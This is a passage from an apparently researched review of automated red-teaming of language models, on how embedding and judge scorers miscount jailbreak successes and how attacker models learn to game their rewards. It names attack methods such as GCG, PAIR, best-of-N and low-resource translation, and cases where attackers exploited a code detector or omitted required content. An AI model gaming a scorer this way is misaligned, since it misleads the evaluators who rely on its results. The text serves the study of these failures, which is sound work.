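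This protection disappears if the score depends on the attacker's own text, as it does with anchors and novelty rewards. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case from financial services. The attacker had to include a given piece of personal information in a text without a detector finding it. It could appear to succeed by leaving the information out, because the detector would then have nothing to find. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues give no credit unless the text contains the information.

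The number of attempts also limits which errors a search finds. An error that appears once in a million random attempts has about a 1% chance of turning up in 10,000, the number that Zymet and colleagues made against each target. But even a small search is still likely to find common errors. If one reply in twenty is a chatty refusal with a high cosine similarity, 100 attempts will almost certainly include one.

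Designers can also restrict what the attacker writes. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) scores each prompt on whether it is coherent and fluent, follows the assigned strategy and stays on the original objective. A prompt that abandons the objective gets almost no credit, however fluent it is. Other systems limit the attacker's choices. Zymet and colleagues build their instructions from a fixed collection of texts, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained an attacker that chooses its next step from a numbered list of actions.

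Like any fluency requirement, such restrictions do little about errors that ordinary prose can trigger.

### Graded and threshold rewards

Mohammedalamen and colleagues studied both a graded cosine reward and a threshold version, which gives 1 for a cosine above 0.7 and 0 otherwise. A graded reward lets the attacker learn before its first success, as the eight failed attempts on the bakery showed. Liu and colleagues use graded scores for this reason, and skip any group of attempts whose rewards are nearly identical.

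But score differences between failures may be mostly error. For the well-defended target in the table, a 0.1 difference in score corresponds to an average difference in harm of only 0.004. An attacker that follows such differences will mostly learn what the scorer overrates.

A threshold reward removes the incentive to push the score beyond the threshold. In the rare-artifact example, picking the highest score out of 1,000 attempts gives a reply with the artifact 86% of the time. If every score above 3 counts equally, about 60% of the passing attempts have the artifact and the rest are harmful. The threshold helps because a reply with the artifact that scores 10 no longer beats a harmful reply that scores 4. However, a harmless reply that barely passes also gets the same reward as a complete leak.

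Near-threshold designs can still work in practice. Padmakumar and colleagues gave 1.0 for a success, 0.2 for a well-formed failure and 0 for an output with no usable attack. Lowering the last two values by 0.2 made no substantial difference.

### Selection and training

Choosing the best of $n$ attempts can make any particular outcome at most $n$ times as likely. If an artifact appears once in a million attempts, choosing the best of 1,000 will select it less than once in 1,000 times. Reinforcement learning has no such limit because each update changes what the attacker tries next, so training can make an artifact common once the attacker has come across it.

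The training method that Liu and colleagues use shows how this could happen. In each of 50 rounds, their attacker makes 12 attempts at each of four goals, which comes to 2,400 attempts in all. An artifact that occurs once in 500 attempts has a 99% chance of appearing at least once. The update then compares each reward $r_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the 12 rewards for the same goal:

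$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+0.1}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose 11 attempts fail with a reward of 0.1, and a harmless reply gets 0.9 by mistake. The mean is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the false success gets an $A_i$ of about 2.3 and each failure gets −0.2. A real success with the same reward would have the same effect.

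*(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared using a learned reward model to select a small language model's answers to arithmetic puzzles with using it to train the language model. Picking the best of five answers raised accuracy from about 43% to 60% on the kinds of puzzle the language model had trained on. Reinforcement learning improved the language model for about 2,500 steps, but its accuracy then fell below where it had started. When it was trained on the true reward instead, its accuracy kept improving.

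Training isn't always worse than selection, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than selection, both to improve the true reward and to over-optimise. At equal scores from the imitation, the two methods gave more similar results, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true reward. They also found that penalising the KL divergence, to keep the model close to its original behaviour, had about the same effect as stopping early.

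Liu and colleagues point out that a false success during training doesn't necessarily show that the attacker has learned to exploit the scorer. They picked out 274 attempts that their language-model judge had counted as successes for what looked like the wrong reason, and one of the researchers reviewed them and confirmed that none had achieved its goal. But an attacker that never updated would also have produced some false successes.

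## Have optimisers been caught exploiting embedding scores?

Researchers need an independent measure of harm to show that a search has exploited its scorer. If the score rises while that measure stays flat or falls, the search has probably found something the scorer overrates. Without it, a rising score could equally mean that the attacks are getting more effective.

The red-teaming experiments closest to the bakery's case either lack such a measure or use another kind of scorer. Captioning and translation offer clearer evidence, but they resemble red-teaming less closely.

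### Red-teaming with an embedding reward

Mohammedalamen and colleagues use cosine similarity both to train an attacker and to measure its success. They attack four small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. At each step, the attacker picks one of five ways to rewrite a prompt, such as shortening or rephrasing it, and a helper model does the rewriting. The target model then answers harmful questions inserted into that prompt. The encoder bge-large-en-v1.5 compares these answers with reference answers from Vicuna, a model without safety training.

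The researchers trained the attacker on 20 questions and repeated the training with five random seeds. For a baseline, they sent the targets the harmful questions unmodified. A reply counts as a success if its cosine is at least 0.7 and it contains none of a list of refusal words. The table gives the ASR, with the average cosine in brackets:

| Target | Unmodified questions | Threshold reward | Graded reward |
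|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.75% (0.58) | 32.4% (0.61) | 36.8% (0.63) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% (0.54) | 31.4% (0.59) | 35.2% (0.61) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% (0.41) | 63.1% (0.65) | 46.4% (0.57) |
| Tiny-aya-global | 38.8% (0.64) | 59.2% (0.68) | 49.4% (0.66) |

The attack success rate rose on every target. Some baselines are imprecise (for Llama-3.2-1B, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 25.6%), but the gain on Qwen3-4B is far too large to be due to chance.

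The attacker's gain is harder to interpret. On Llama-3.2-1B with the graded reward, the ASR rose by 23 percentage points but the average cosine rose by only 0.05. Two patterns could produce these averages. If 23% of the replies changed completely, each gaining about 0.22, and the others stayed as they were, that would suggest the attacker got past refusals. If many replies started just below the threshold and gained a little, that would suggest it pushed harmless replies over the threshold.

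Failed attempts also started close to the threshold. Mohammedalamen and colleagues report that the targets refused most of the unmodified questions, yet the average baseline cosine on Llama-3.2-1B was 0.58. Even if every success had scored 1, the failures would still have averaged 0.51. That is only slightly above the 0.4 to 0.5 that other researchers measured for unrelated texts with encoders of the same family, so it needn't reflect any harmful content.

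The paper follows one question, how to teach children to access and use firearms, through an attack on this target. The target first refused in one short sentence, which had a cosine of 0.35. After 12 steps, a reply reached 0.78 but still counted as a failure. The paper doesn't show that reply, but its cosine was high enough to pass, so the filter for refusal words presumably caught it. If so, the reply is a real counterpart to the bakery's chatty refusal.

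At step 18 the target wrote a long reply with a cosine of 0.93, which the paper presents as a successful attack. In the printed excerpt, the target tells parents to check local laws, judge whether the child is mature enough, store guns safely and find a qualified instructor. Most of this is ordinary safety advice, though some readers may think a model shouldn't answer the question at all. The high cosine suggests that Vicuna's reference answer was much the same kind of text, in which case the scorer correctly matched the reply to a reference that wasn't very harmful.

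This example shows how a change of topic can raise the values in both columns of the table. A target that discusses the subject instead of giving a one-line refusal will produce higher cosines and fewer refusal words, whether or not it says anything dangerous.

### Graded and threshold rewards compared

If the attacker had exploited the cosine, the graded reward should have produced higher cosines but fewer successes than the threshold reward. On Qwen3-4B and Tiny-aya-global, the graded reward produced fewer successes, but average cosines were also lower. The attacker seems to have done worse on the score it was trained to raise, which looks more like poor learning than exploitation. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that frequent feedback helps against targets that refuse often, but can hinder the attacker on easier targets if the cosine is poorly aligned with success.

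The paper describes the graded reward in two conflicting ways, which complicates this. The main text defines it as the average cosine over the questions, but the appendix defines it as the highest cosine divided by the maximum number of steps. If the code follows the appendix, the attacker had an incentive to improve one reply and neglect the rest, so a low average would be unsurprising. Rewarding the maximum would also favour whichever reply the scorer overrated most.

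The threshold reward has a different problem because it is in effect the reported ASR. The appendix defines the reward as the share of replies that pass both the cosine test and the refusal-word test. The 63.1% on Qwen3-4B therefore measures how well the attacker did at the exact task it was trained on.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues' doubts about language-model judges are a good reason not to trust one alone. But a judge whose errors differed from the encoder's would still have helped show whether the new successes were real.

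Some of the reference answers may be refusals, which adds more uncertainty. If the ASR covers the same 20 questions as the training, a single bad reference could account for up to five percentage points, although the refusal-word filter should catch the most obvious cases. The study shows that an attacker can raise an embedding score, but not how much of the result reflects harm and how much reflects artifacts.

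### A detector that only looked for code

NVIDIA's work on a general-purpose red-teaming model contains a clearer case of exploitation, though the scorer didn't use embeddings. In early trials, Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker on one goal at a time. The reward came from a detector in garak, an open-source tool for testing language models. For the goal of eliciting malware, the detector checked only whether the reply contained code, because whether code is malicious often depends on who runs it and why.

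The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a security script. The target usually responded with some code, and the detector recorded a success. The attacker could also learn to repeat an example attack from its instructions, unless the reward penalised this.

Padmakumar and colleagues then trained an attacker on 15 goals with a language-model judge. For each goal, another model wrote five yes-or-no questions for the judge to answer about the target's reply. They found no significant examples of reward hacking in these runs, which they attribute to the detailed instructions and the variety of the questions. This makes sense, since a trick that satisfies the questions for one goal may fail on the other 14. But they changed the scorer, the number of goals and the instructions at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

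The success rates don't rule out some hidden exploitation. On the training goals, the attack success rate rose from 33.9% to 85.0%, as scored by a larger judge that used the same kind of questions. On goals held out of training, which garak's detectors scored, it rose only from 20.9% to 29.4%. The gap could arise because the attacker had partly adapted to its judge or because the held-out goals were unfamiliar. On some held-out goals, no attack succeeded because the description of the goal no longer matched what the detector looked for.

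The researchers didn't have people evaluate the results systematically, partly because some goals require specialist knowledge. When they read samples themselves, they found that the detector sometimes counted a success when the target had refused the exact request but supplied related code, and sometimes missed code that was there.

This project also used an embedding score, but to reward diversity rather than harm. In some runs, the attacker received an extra reward for attacks with a low average cosine similarity to a set of reference attacks. The extra reward increased both diversity and success on the held-out goals with one combination of settings. But when it was added to the combination that had worked best without it, training collapsed and the attacker seldom succeeded.

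Padmakumar and colleagues couldn't explain the collapse. An attacker that optimised for diversity instead of success would produce this result. Hong and colleagues' novelty reward could similarly favour a new failure over a familiar success. The appendix gives the reward for a successful attack in these runs as 0.2, compared with 1.0 elsewhere in the paper. If that isn't a misprint, it would make diversity relatively more valuable. However, the same figure appears for the run that went well, and the researchers think better settings might prevent the collapse.

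### Contrastive scorers in captioning and translation

Image captioning allows a better test of a contrastive scorer, because researchers can also measure a caption's quality in other ways. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022), researchers at the University of North Carolina and Adobe trained a captioning model using CLIP's score as the reward. The reward is 2.5 times the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings, or zero if the similarity is negative. The model first learned to imitate human-written captions, then trained on the reward for another 25 passes through the data.

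In the table below, CIDEr measures how much a caption's wording overlaps with human-written captions of the same image. The last column shows how often searching with the caption returned the right image first.

| Training | CLIP reward | CIDEr | Right image first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CLIP reward | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIP reward and grammar score | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

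Without the factor of 2.5, the average cosine rose only from about 0.30 to 0.34, while CIDEr fell by 90%. One caption, for a picture of an airport, starts sensibly, then repeats a phrase about a terminal window and ends in a string of unconnected nouns. CLIP learned to match images with captions, not to predict text, so its training did little to make it score ungrammatical captions lower.

The captions did improve in some ways. Searches using them found the right image more often than searches using captions written by people, which succeeded 29.5% of the time, but that comparison isn't independent because the search also used CLIP. Better evidence comes from a new dataset in which people listed what they saw in 1,000 images. The share of their words that appeared in the model's captions rose from 11.6% to 20.8% for backgrounds and from 13.0% to 26.4% for objects. This measure favours long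 captions because it doesn't penalise superfluous words, but it suggests that the model added real detail along with the junk. CIDEr would also miss some of this detail, since people's captions often leave it out.

The researchers then trained CLIP's text encoder to recognise captions with repeated, missing or shuffled words, and added the resulting grammar score to the reward. This removed most of the junk and restored much of the lost CIDEr. People preferred these captions to those from imitation alone by 49.0% to 41.8%, and the rest were ties. The comparison didn't include captions from the plain CLIP reward, so it doesn't show how bad people would have found those.

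A contrastive reward can also work largely as intended. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used one to improve a language model's Tibetan. Their encoder learned from pairs of Chinese and Tibetan sentences with the same meaning. For each output, they computed its cosine $s$ with a reference text, and rewarded only the part above a threshold $\tau$:

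$$R_{\text{sim}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s\le\tau\\[4pt] \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } s>\tau\end{cases}$$

The threshold corresponds to the quality the model had already reached after a short period of ordinary training. With a threshold of 0.5, a cosine of 0.6 would earn 0.2 and a cosine of 0.9 would earn 0.8.

On translation between Tibetan and Chinese, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.559 to 0.716. BLEU, a measure of word overlap that wasn't part of the reward, also rose, from 0.395 to 0.452. Tibetan headlines showed the same pattern. The captioning model, by contrast, got much worse on a measure it wasn't trained to maximise.

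Training with the embedding reward didn't always beat ordinary imitation. Zhang and colleagues trained models both ways on the same data and had GPT-5.2 compare their outputs. It preferred the embedding-trained model's headlines (51.2% to 35.1%) but the imitation-trained model's translations (59.2% to 33.5%).

Zhang and colleagues added a simple script check to the reward because a multilingual encoder may give a high score to a mixture of Tibetan and Chinese. Without the check, the model often mixed the two languages, which they describe as reward hacking. Their figures don't clearly support this description. A model that had successfully exploited the encoder would have kept its cosine similarity high, but the only run they report without the check, which rewarded BLEU as well as similarity, ended with an average cosine of 0.231, far below every run with the check.

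Several differences could explain why this reward held up better than the captioning one. The encoder was trained on translations, so it measured similarity in close to the way the researchers wanted. Training also made only one pass through the data, with small updates, so the model had less opportunity to find the encoder's errors.

### One translation for every sentence

Translation research has produced sentences that score well whatever the correct translation is, which is an extreme kind of false success. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models normally, then trained them further to maximise one automatic score at a time. One of these scores was BLEURT, which compares a translation with a reference translation. BLEURT builds on BERT, but its makers trained it to predict a quality score directly instead of using contrastive training.

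When an English-to-German translation model maximised BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. It translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same clumsy hotel review, and another 386 as a version that differed by one capital letter. Together these made up 36% of its translations. BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123", and 0.83 when the reference was an unrelated sentence about sunshine.

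The hotel review behaves like a hub, but Yan and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the training data. The translation corpus contained many hotel reviews, so the translation model could easily produce one. BLEURT's training data drew on similar text, which may have led it to score such sentences too highly.

The same experiment gave very different results for other scores and for translation into English. Maximising BLEURT didn't cause a breakdown when the models translated into English. When the English-to-German model maximised COMET, another score trained to predict quality, COMET rose by 13% and BLEU fell by 15%, a much milder decline. Maximising BARTScore, which uses the probability a language model assigns to a translation and doesn't compare embeddings, led the model to repeat a single word.

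BERTScore is the most relevant of the other scorers because it matches the words in two texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It was also among the safest. Maximising BERTScore raised it by only 0.7%, and the other scores mostly stayed level or improved slightly. This may be because it compares individual words rather than compressing a whole text into one embedding. It may also be because the model considered only 12 candidate translations at a time, and none exposed a serious error.

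BERT embeddings did cause problems in an earlier experiment with a different reward. In *BERT as a Teacher*, Schmidt and Hofmann (2020) trained a model to write sentences like those in a collection of books. They rewarded each word for having an embedding close to one from the books. Used alone, this reward led the model to repeat common function words and punctuation, which seem to have embeddings unlike those of other words. They therefore gave the embedding reward a weight of only a quarter and based the rest on matching short sequences of words.

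With the combined reward, 95% of the sentences contained direct speech, compared with 40% in the books. Exploitation of the embeddings can't be the main cause, because the figure was 99% when the researchers rewarded only matching word sequences. Schmidt and Hofmann suggest that reinforcement learning itself tends to narrow a model's output to a few templates.

A separate fluency check did not reveal this narrowing. The model's sentences had a perplexity of 118 under GPT-2, close to the 111 for real sentences (lower means more predictable). But the proportion of distinct two-word sequences was 0.13 in the model's sentences, compared with 0.74 in the real ones.

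### Errors that accuracy tests miss

A scorer can do well on an ordinary test and still choose badly from a large pool. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested this without training a model on the score. They had a translation model produce 100 candidates for each sentence and chose the one that was most similar, on average, to the others:

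$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in C}\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h'\in C}u(x,h,h')$$

Here $x$ is the original sentence, $C$ is the set of candidates, and $u$ is an automatic score for $h$ with $h'$ as the reference.

Translations chosen for their COMET scores often contained wrong numbers, including one that moved an event from 1970 to 1980. Amrhein and Sennrich checked every apparent error by hand. About 4.5% of numbers were wrong with two scores based on word or character overlap, compared with 7.2% with one version of COMET and 16.6% with a newer version. The translations chosen with COMET also misspelled names more often.

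Earlier tests missed this weakness because they compared a correct translation with a copy with swapped numbers, and COMET usually scored the correct one higher. In a pool of 100 candidates, however, a translation with a wrong number can get the highest score because of the rest of its wording. Amrhein and Sennrich trained COMET on artificial examples of such errors, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

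COMET isn't contrastive, but its weakness with numbers resembles the one Frias found in an embedding scorer. A search might therefore turn up a fake harbour cake recipe just by keeping the highest-scoring of 100 replies.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found the same mismatch between accuracy and robustness in a similarity score computed by a language model. They trained models to write critiques of chatbot replies and rewarded critiques that resembled human-written ones. On 49 hand-labelled examples, the most accurate version of the score was the share of the human's points that the model's critique also made. It was right about 94% of the time with the strongest judge.

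In training, the model learned to write far too many criticisms so that some would match the reference, and its benchmark results got worse. Wang and colleagues switched to a score that also penalises superfluous points. After longer training, the model began to repeat identical criticisms, and the researchers had to tell the judge to check for repetition. These failures suggest that replacing an embedding with a language model doesn't by itself prevent a score based on similarity to a reference from being exploited.

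### How closely the cases match red-teaming

The cases differ in the kind of scorer, and in whether the system being optimised writes the text that the scorer reads.

| Case | Contrastive scorer? | Does the optimised system write the scored text? | Evidence beyond the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammedalamen and colleagues | Yes | No, the target does | One printed reply, mostly safety advice |
| Padmakumar and colleagues, code detector | No embedding | No, the target does | Vague requests counted as successes |
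| *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* | Yes | Yes | More detail, but broken grammar |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Word overlap improved |
| Yan and colleagues, BLEURT | No | Yes | BLEU fell to zero |
| Yan and colleagues, BERTScore | No | Yes | Other scores held steady |
| Schmidt and Hofmann, embeddings alone | No | Yes | Repeated words and punctuation |
| Amrhein and Sennrich | No | Yes, by selection only | More wrong numbers |

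The experiments show that a red-teaming attacker can exploit a crude detector, and that a captioning model can exploit a contrastive embedding score. We can only infer from these two results that a red-teaming attacker exploits a contrastive embedding score in the same way, because the experiment that combines such an attacker with such a score has no independent judge to confirm it.

The captioning result may not transfer to a harm reward, because the attacker would have to make the target write a string of unconnected nouns. Wrong quantities and on-topic safety advice are easier to get because they occur in ordinary replies. The captioning result is a closer analogy for anchors and novelty rewards, which score the attacker's own text.

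The success with Tibetan also offers limited reassurance, because the goal of translation is almost entirely to match the meaning of a reference. A harmful reply has to give the user something dangerous, and a safety lecture on the same subject can be very similar to that reply without giving the user anything dangerous.

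## How much can this distort red-team findings?

Even a fairly accurate scorer can count more false successes than real ones if real successes are rare or the search makes many attempts. This can happen without the attacker exploiting the scorer, and exploitation makes the errors more frequent.

### Precision

Precision depends on three rates. Let $\pi$ be the share of attempts that really succeed. The scorer's sensitivity $\eta$, also called recall, is the share of real successes that it counts. Its false-positive rate $\phi$ is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Out of all attempts, the scorer counts a share $\pi\eta$ correctly and a share $(1-\pi)\phi$ by mistake, so

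$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\eta}{\pi\eta+(1-\pi)\phi}$$

In the bakery example, with 20 real leaks in 1,000 attempts, a scorer with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would count 18 of the leaks and 49 of the 980 failures as successes. Precision would be 18/67, or about 27%, and the reported ASR would be 6.7% instead of the true 2%. Catching every leak would raise precision only to 29%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise it to 65%.

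Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Security* that their red-teaming tool recorded many successful attacks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase from the request. They estimate that simple pattern-matching scorers have a sensitivity of about 90% and a false-positive rate of about 30%. At those rates, if 5% of attempts succeed, only about 14% of the reported successes are real. Both rates are rough estimates, but the refusals closely resemble the bakery's chatty refusal.

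### Repeated attempts

Many studies report the share of behaviours that an attack broke at least once. If a scorer has a false-positive rate of $f$ and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $K$ failed tries is

$$1-(1-f)^K$$

If a judge wrongly scores 1% of failed attempts as successes, the chance of at least one false positive in 150 independent attempts is about 78%. A study that counts a behaviour as broken after a single success would therefore report that the attack broke about 78% of the behaviours even if it broke none. Zymet and colleagues allowed up to 150 attempts per behaviour in their HarmBench test, but their judge's false-positive rate in that test is unknown.

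*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) showed how much repetition can matter. The researchers sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. A keyword rule counted a success on all 50 requests, a trained classifier on 80%, and a language-model judge on 50%. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42%. Some replies without a stock refusal were incoherent text containing words from the request.

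Errors are rarely independent, however. Suppose the 1% of errors all come from a tenth of the behaviours, where the scorer is wrong 10% of the time. After 150 tries, it will have falsely marked nearly all of that tenth as broken and none of the rest, for a total of about 10% of behaviours instead of 78%. For a given average error rate, this total is highest when every behaviour has the same rate. A target that keeps giving the same refusal also limits false positives, because an embedding scorer gives identical texts identical scores.

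If the scorer consistently misjudges one kind of refusal, its errors are correlated, and ten false successes of that kind are hardly better evidence than one. An attacker that learns from its scores can also make errors more common. If provoking chatty refusals raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%, the scorer would mark 99% of behaviours as broken after 150 tries each, assuming independent errors at the new rate.

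Successes that take many tries deserve less trust than early ones. Suppose a target has a real weakness in 20 of 100 behaviours, where each try succeeds 20% of the time, and none in the other 80. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the expected results are:

| Tries per behaviour | Weak behaviours counted as broken | Safe behaviours counted as broken | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
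| 1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 5% |
| 20 | 19.7 | 14.6 | 34% |
| 150 | 20.0 | 62.3 | 82% |

By the twentieth try, the scorer has counted nearly all the weak behaviours, so almost everything it counts after that is a false positive. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in programming, where a false positive is a program that passes its tests but contains a bug. The false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts because the models solved the easy tasks early. In mathematics, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) had experts recheck answers that an automatic checker had accepted. These answers were more often wrong when the model had needed more attempts, and language-model judges underestimated how many were wrong.

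When a target is well defended, every counted success may be false. *Snare* (2026) tested a defence against an attack that counts any reply without a stock refusal as a success. On two of the three defended models, all of the counted successes were harmless replies, and on the third, 96% were.

### Human labels on counted successes

*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how often counted successes are real. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and tested four open models, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 32B. They used five attack methods:

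- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged and samples several replies.
- GCG searches for added text that makes the target likely to begin by agreeing.
- GCG-REINFORCE does the same but also uses a judge's scores to guide the search.
- PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly.
- Best-of-N tries many randomly altered copies of the request, up to 10,000, and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful.

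The StrongREJECT judge first scored all the replies, and people then labelled only those it had scored as harmful, using a scale from 1 to 5 on which 3 or more meant harmful. The labels measured whether the target had complied, not whether its answer would work, so a fake harbour cake recipe would have counted as harmful.

The study has 6,642 labels, 2,370 from the researchers and 4,272 from hired labellers. (The paper once gives the total as 6,442, apparently by mistake.) People rated 1,437 replies (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. The paper swaps these percentages, but it also reports that labels became rarer towards the harmful end of the scale, which agrees with the counts. StrongREJECT's precision on the whole collection was therefore about 22%. This figure depends on the mix of attacks, since some contributed more replies than others.

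The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B to direct prompts, and on 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. One judge scored a random harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B above a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

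The paper concludes that judges perform close to chance in adversarial settings. This is too broad, because the only harmless replies in the test were ones StrongREJECT had already misjudged. The test left out the plain refusals that make up most of a red-teaming log, and the judges would probably do much better on those. But the reported results rarely include plain refusals. They do include replies like the ones tested, so the judges' poor accuracy on these replies matters for precision.

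The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. In three of the four cases, a judge's accuracy fell from between 51% and 59% on the full set to between 17% and 30% on replies that every other judge had misclassified. A second judge adds little when errors overlap this much. Noumi and colleagues calculate that a good second scorer could raise precision from 14% to 57% in their example if its errors were independent of the first scorer's, but would add nothing if it always repeated them.

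Human ratings of how harmful the replies were stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, and so did the judges' accuracy. The judges' scores didn't consistently rise either, so the flat ratings aren't good evidence that the attackers were exploiting the judges. The researchers suggest that the ratings stayed flat because these attacks mainly get the target to stop refusing, and StrongREJECT's filter had already removed most refusals. A successful attack could therefore produce harmful replies more often over time without making the labelled ones any worse.

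When the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision on that attack, best-of-N fell from first place to last in the case they highlight. It makes the most attempts, so it has the most chances to be wrongly scored as successful.

The correction may underestimate how many behaviours best-of-N really breaks, because it assumes only one counted success per behaviour. If precision is 20% and a behaviour has ten counted successes with independent errors, the chance that at least one is real is 89%. The paper recommends collecting several counted successes for each behaviour. This helps less when the errors are correlated, and the agreement among judges suggests that they often are.

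### What applies to embedding scorers

These judges are language models, so their accuracy figures don't apply to embedding scorers. But the same arithmetic applies to any scorer that classifies replies as successes or failures, so a long best-of-N search would collect false successes from an embedding scorer too.

The variation between targets probably also carries over to embedding scorers. Cosine similarity can change with the length of a reply and with how much of the question it repeats, and models differ in both. A language-model judge can compare the reply with the request and recognise a refusal. An embedding scorer measures only the reply's distance from a reference answer, so it may do worse on chatty refusals. The work described here includes no comparable set of human labels for embedding scorers, so this is a guess.

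### Comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 chances on each request, while the older one produced a single final reply, so the two rates were not comparable. The researchers liken this to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. When they sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, the ASR reached 83%. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model and requests, though with a different judge.

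Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna without changing the scorer. An attack that rewrites requests initially beat one that uses fictional scenarios by 64% to 32%. When they gave the rewriting attack fewer chances and the fictional-scenario attack more, the rewriting attack lost by 16% to 66%.

Even with equal numbers of attempts, a scorer can misrank two targets if its error rates differ between them. The expected ASR per attempt is

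$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\eta\pi+\phi(1-\pi)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true attack success rate is 50% on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the expected measured success rate is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge's errors differ in a way that overall accuracy doesn't show. Its sensitivity is 76% and its false-positive rate is 16% on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

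Suppose the bakery compares two chatbots that each leak the recipe in 2% of attempts. The first refuses in a few words, and the second explains at length why it can't discuss butter or ovens. If an embedding scorer has a sensitivity of 90% on both, but a false-positive rate of 1% on the first and 20% on the second, the measured ASRs are 2.8% and 21%. The bakery would then reject the second chatbot even though both leak equally often.

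In practice, changing the judge has reversed rankings of models. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave it 64% and 36%.

Rankings of attacks are just as sensitive to the scoring method. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models. Translating requests into less common languages ranked first under both the keyword rule (96%) and the trained classifier (63%), but last under the language-model judge (2.7%). When they read 50 of the final replies from Vicuna, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. An embedding scorer might also overrate such replies, since a restated request shares its topic with a harmful answer. The language-model judge's ranking may be wrong too, because Nguyen and colleagues hadn't validated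 the judge and two of the attacks used the same model during their search.

Even a perfect scorer wouldn't help if the requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test set. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the relevant policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. If a red-teamer took its reference answers from such a set, a high cosine similarity could correctly indicate a match with a harmless answer.

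### Missed harms

Some scorers miss far more successful attacks than they falsely report. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a dedicated safety classifier with three language-model judges. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. The language-model judges had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The reported attack success rate (ASR) equals the true ASR multiplied by recall and divided by precision. The classifier would therefore overstate the ASR by about 17%, while the judge with the lowest recall would report less than a tenth of the true ASR.

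Misses can also be concentrated in one style of reply. For the attack that uses fictional scenarios, Nguyen and colleagues' trained classifier found no successes on any of the three models, while their language-model judge found a 37% success rate. Without human labels, these results don't show which scorer was wrong, but researchers using only the classifier would have concluded that the attack was harmless.

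Some tools also record an attack as failed if the scorer can't evaluate the reply, for instance because of an error or a blocked reply. Noumi and colleagues warn that this may hide the most serious cases, because a provider's filter is more likely to block a reply if the attack worked.

In a search, a miss affects later attempts too. If the bakery's chatbot tells the recipe as a rhyme and the scorer gives it 0.60, an attacker with a threshold reward learns that rhymes don't work. It will try fewer of them, so the final log may contain no rhymes to recheck. A low ASR would then be partly the result of the attacker learning to avoid rhymes.

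### Diversity

A diversity figure is unreliable when it comes from the same embedding model that supplied the attacker's novelty reward. An attacker that earned the reward by rewording one trick will look diverse in the results too.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, argue that distance between embeddings doesn't guarantee variety in kinds of harm or styles of attack. They instead reward attackers for covering combinations of harm and attack style, and report 27.6% better coverage than earlier methods. Some of that advantage is expected, because they trained their attackers on the same kind of coverage they measured.

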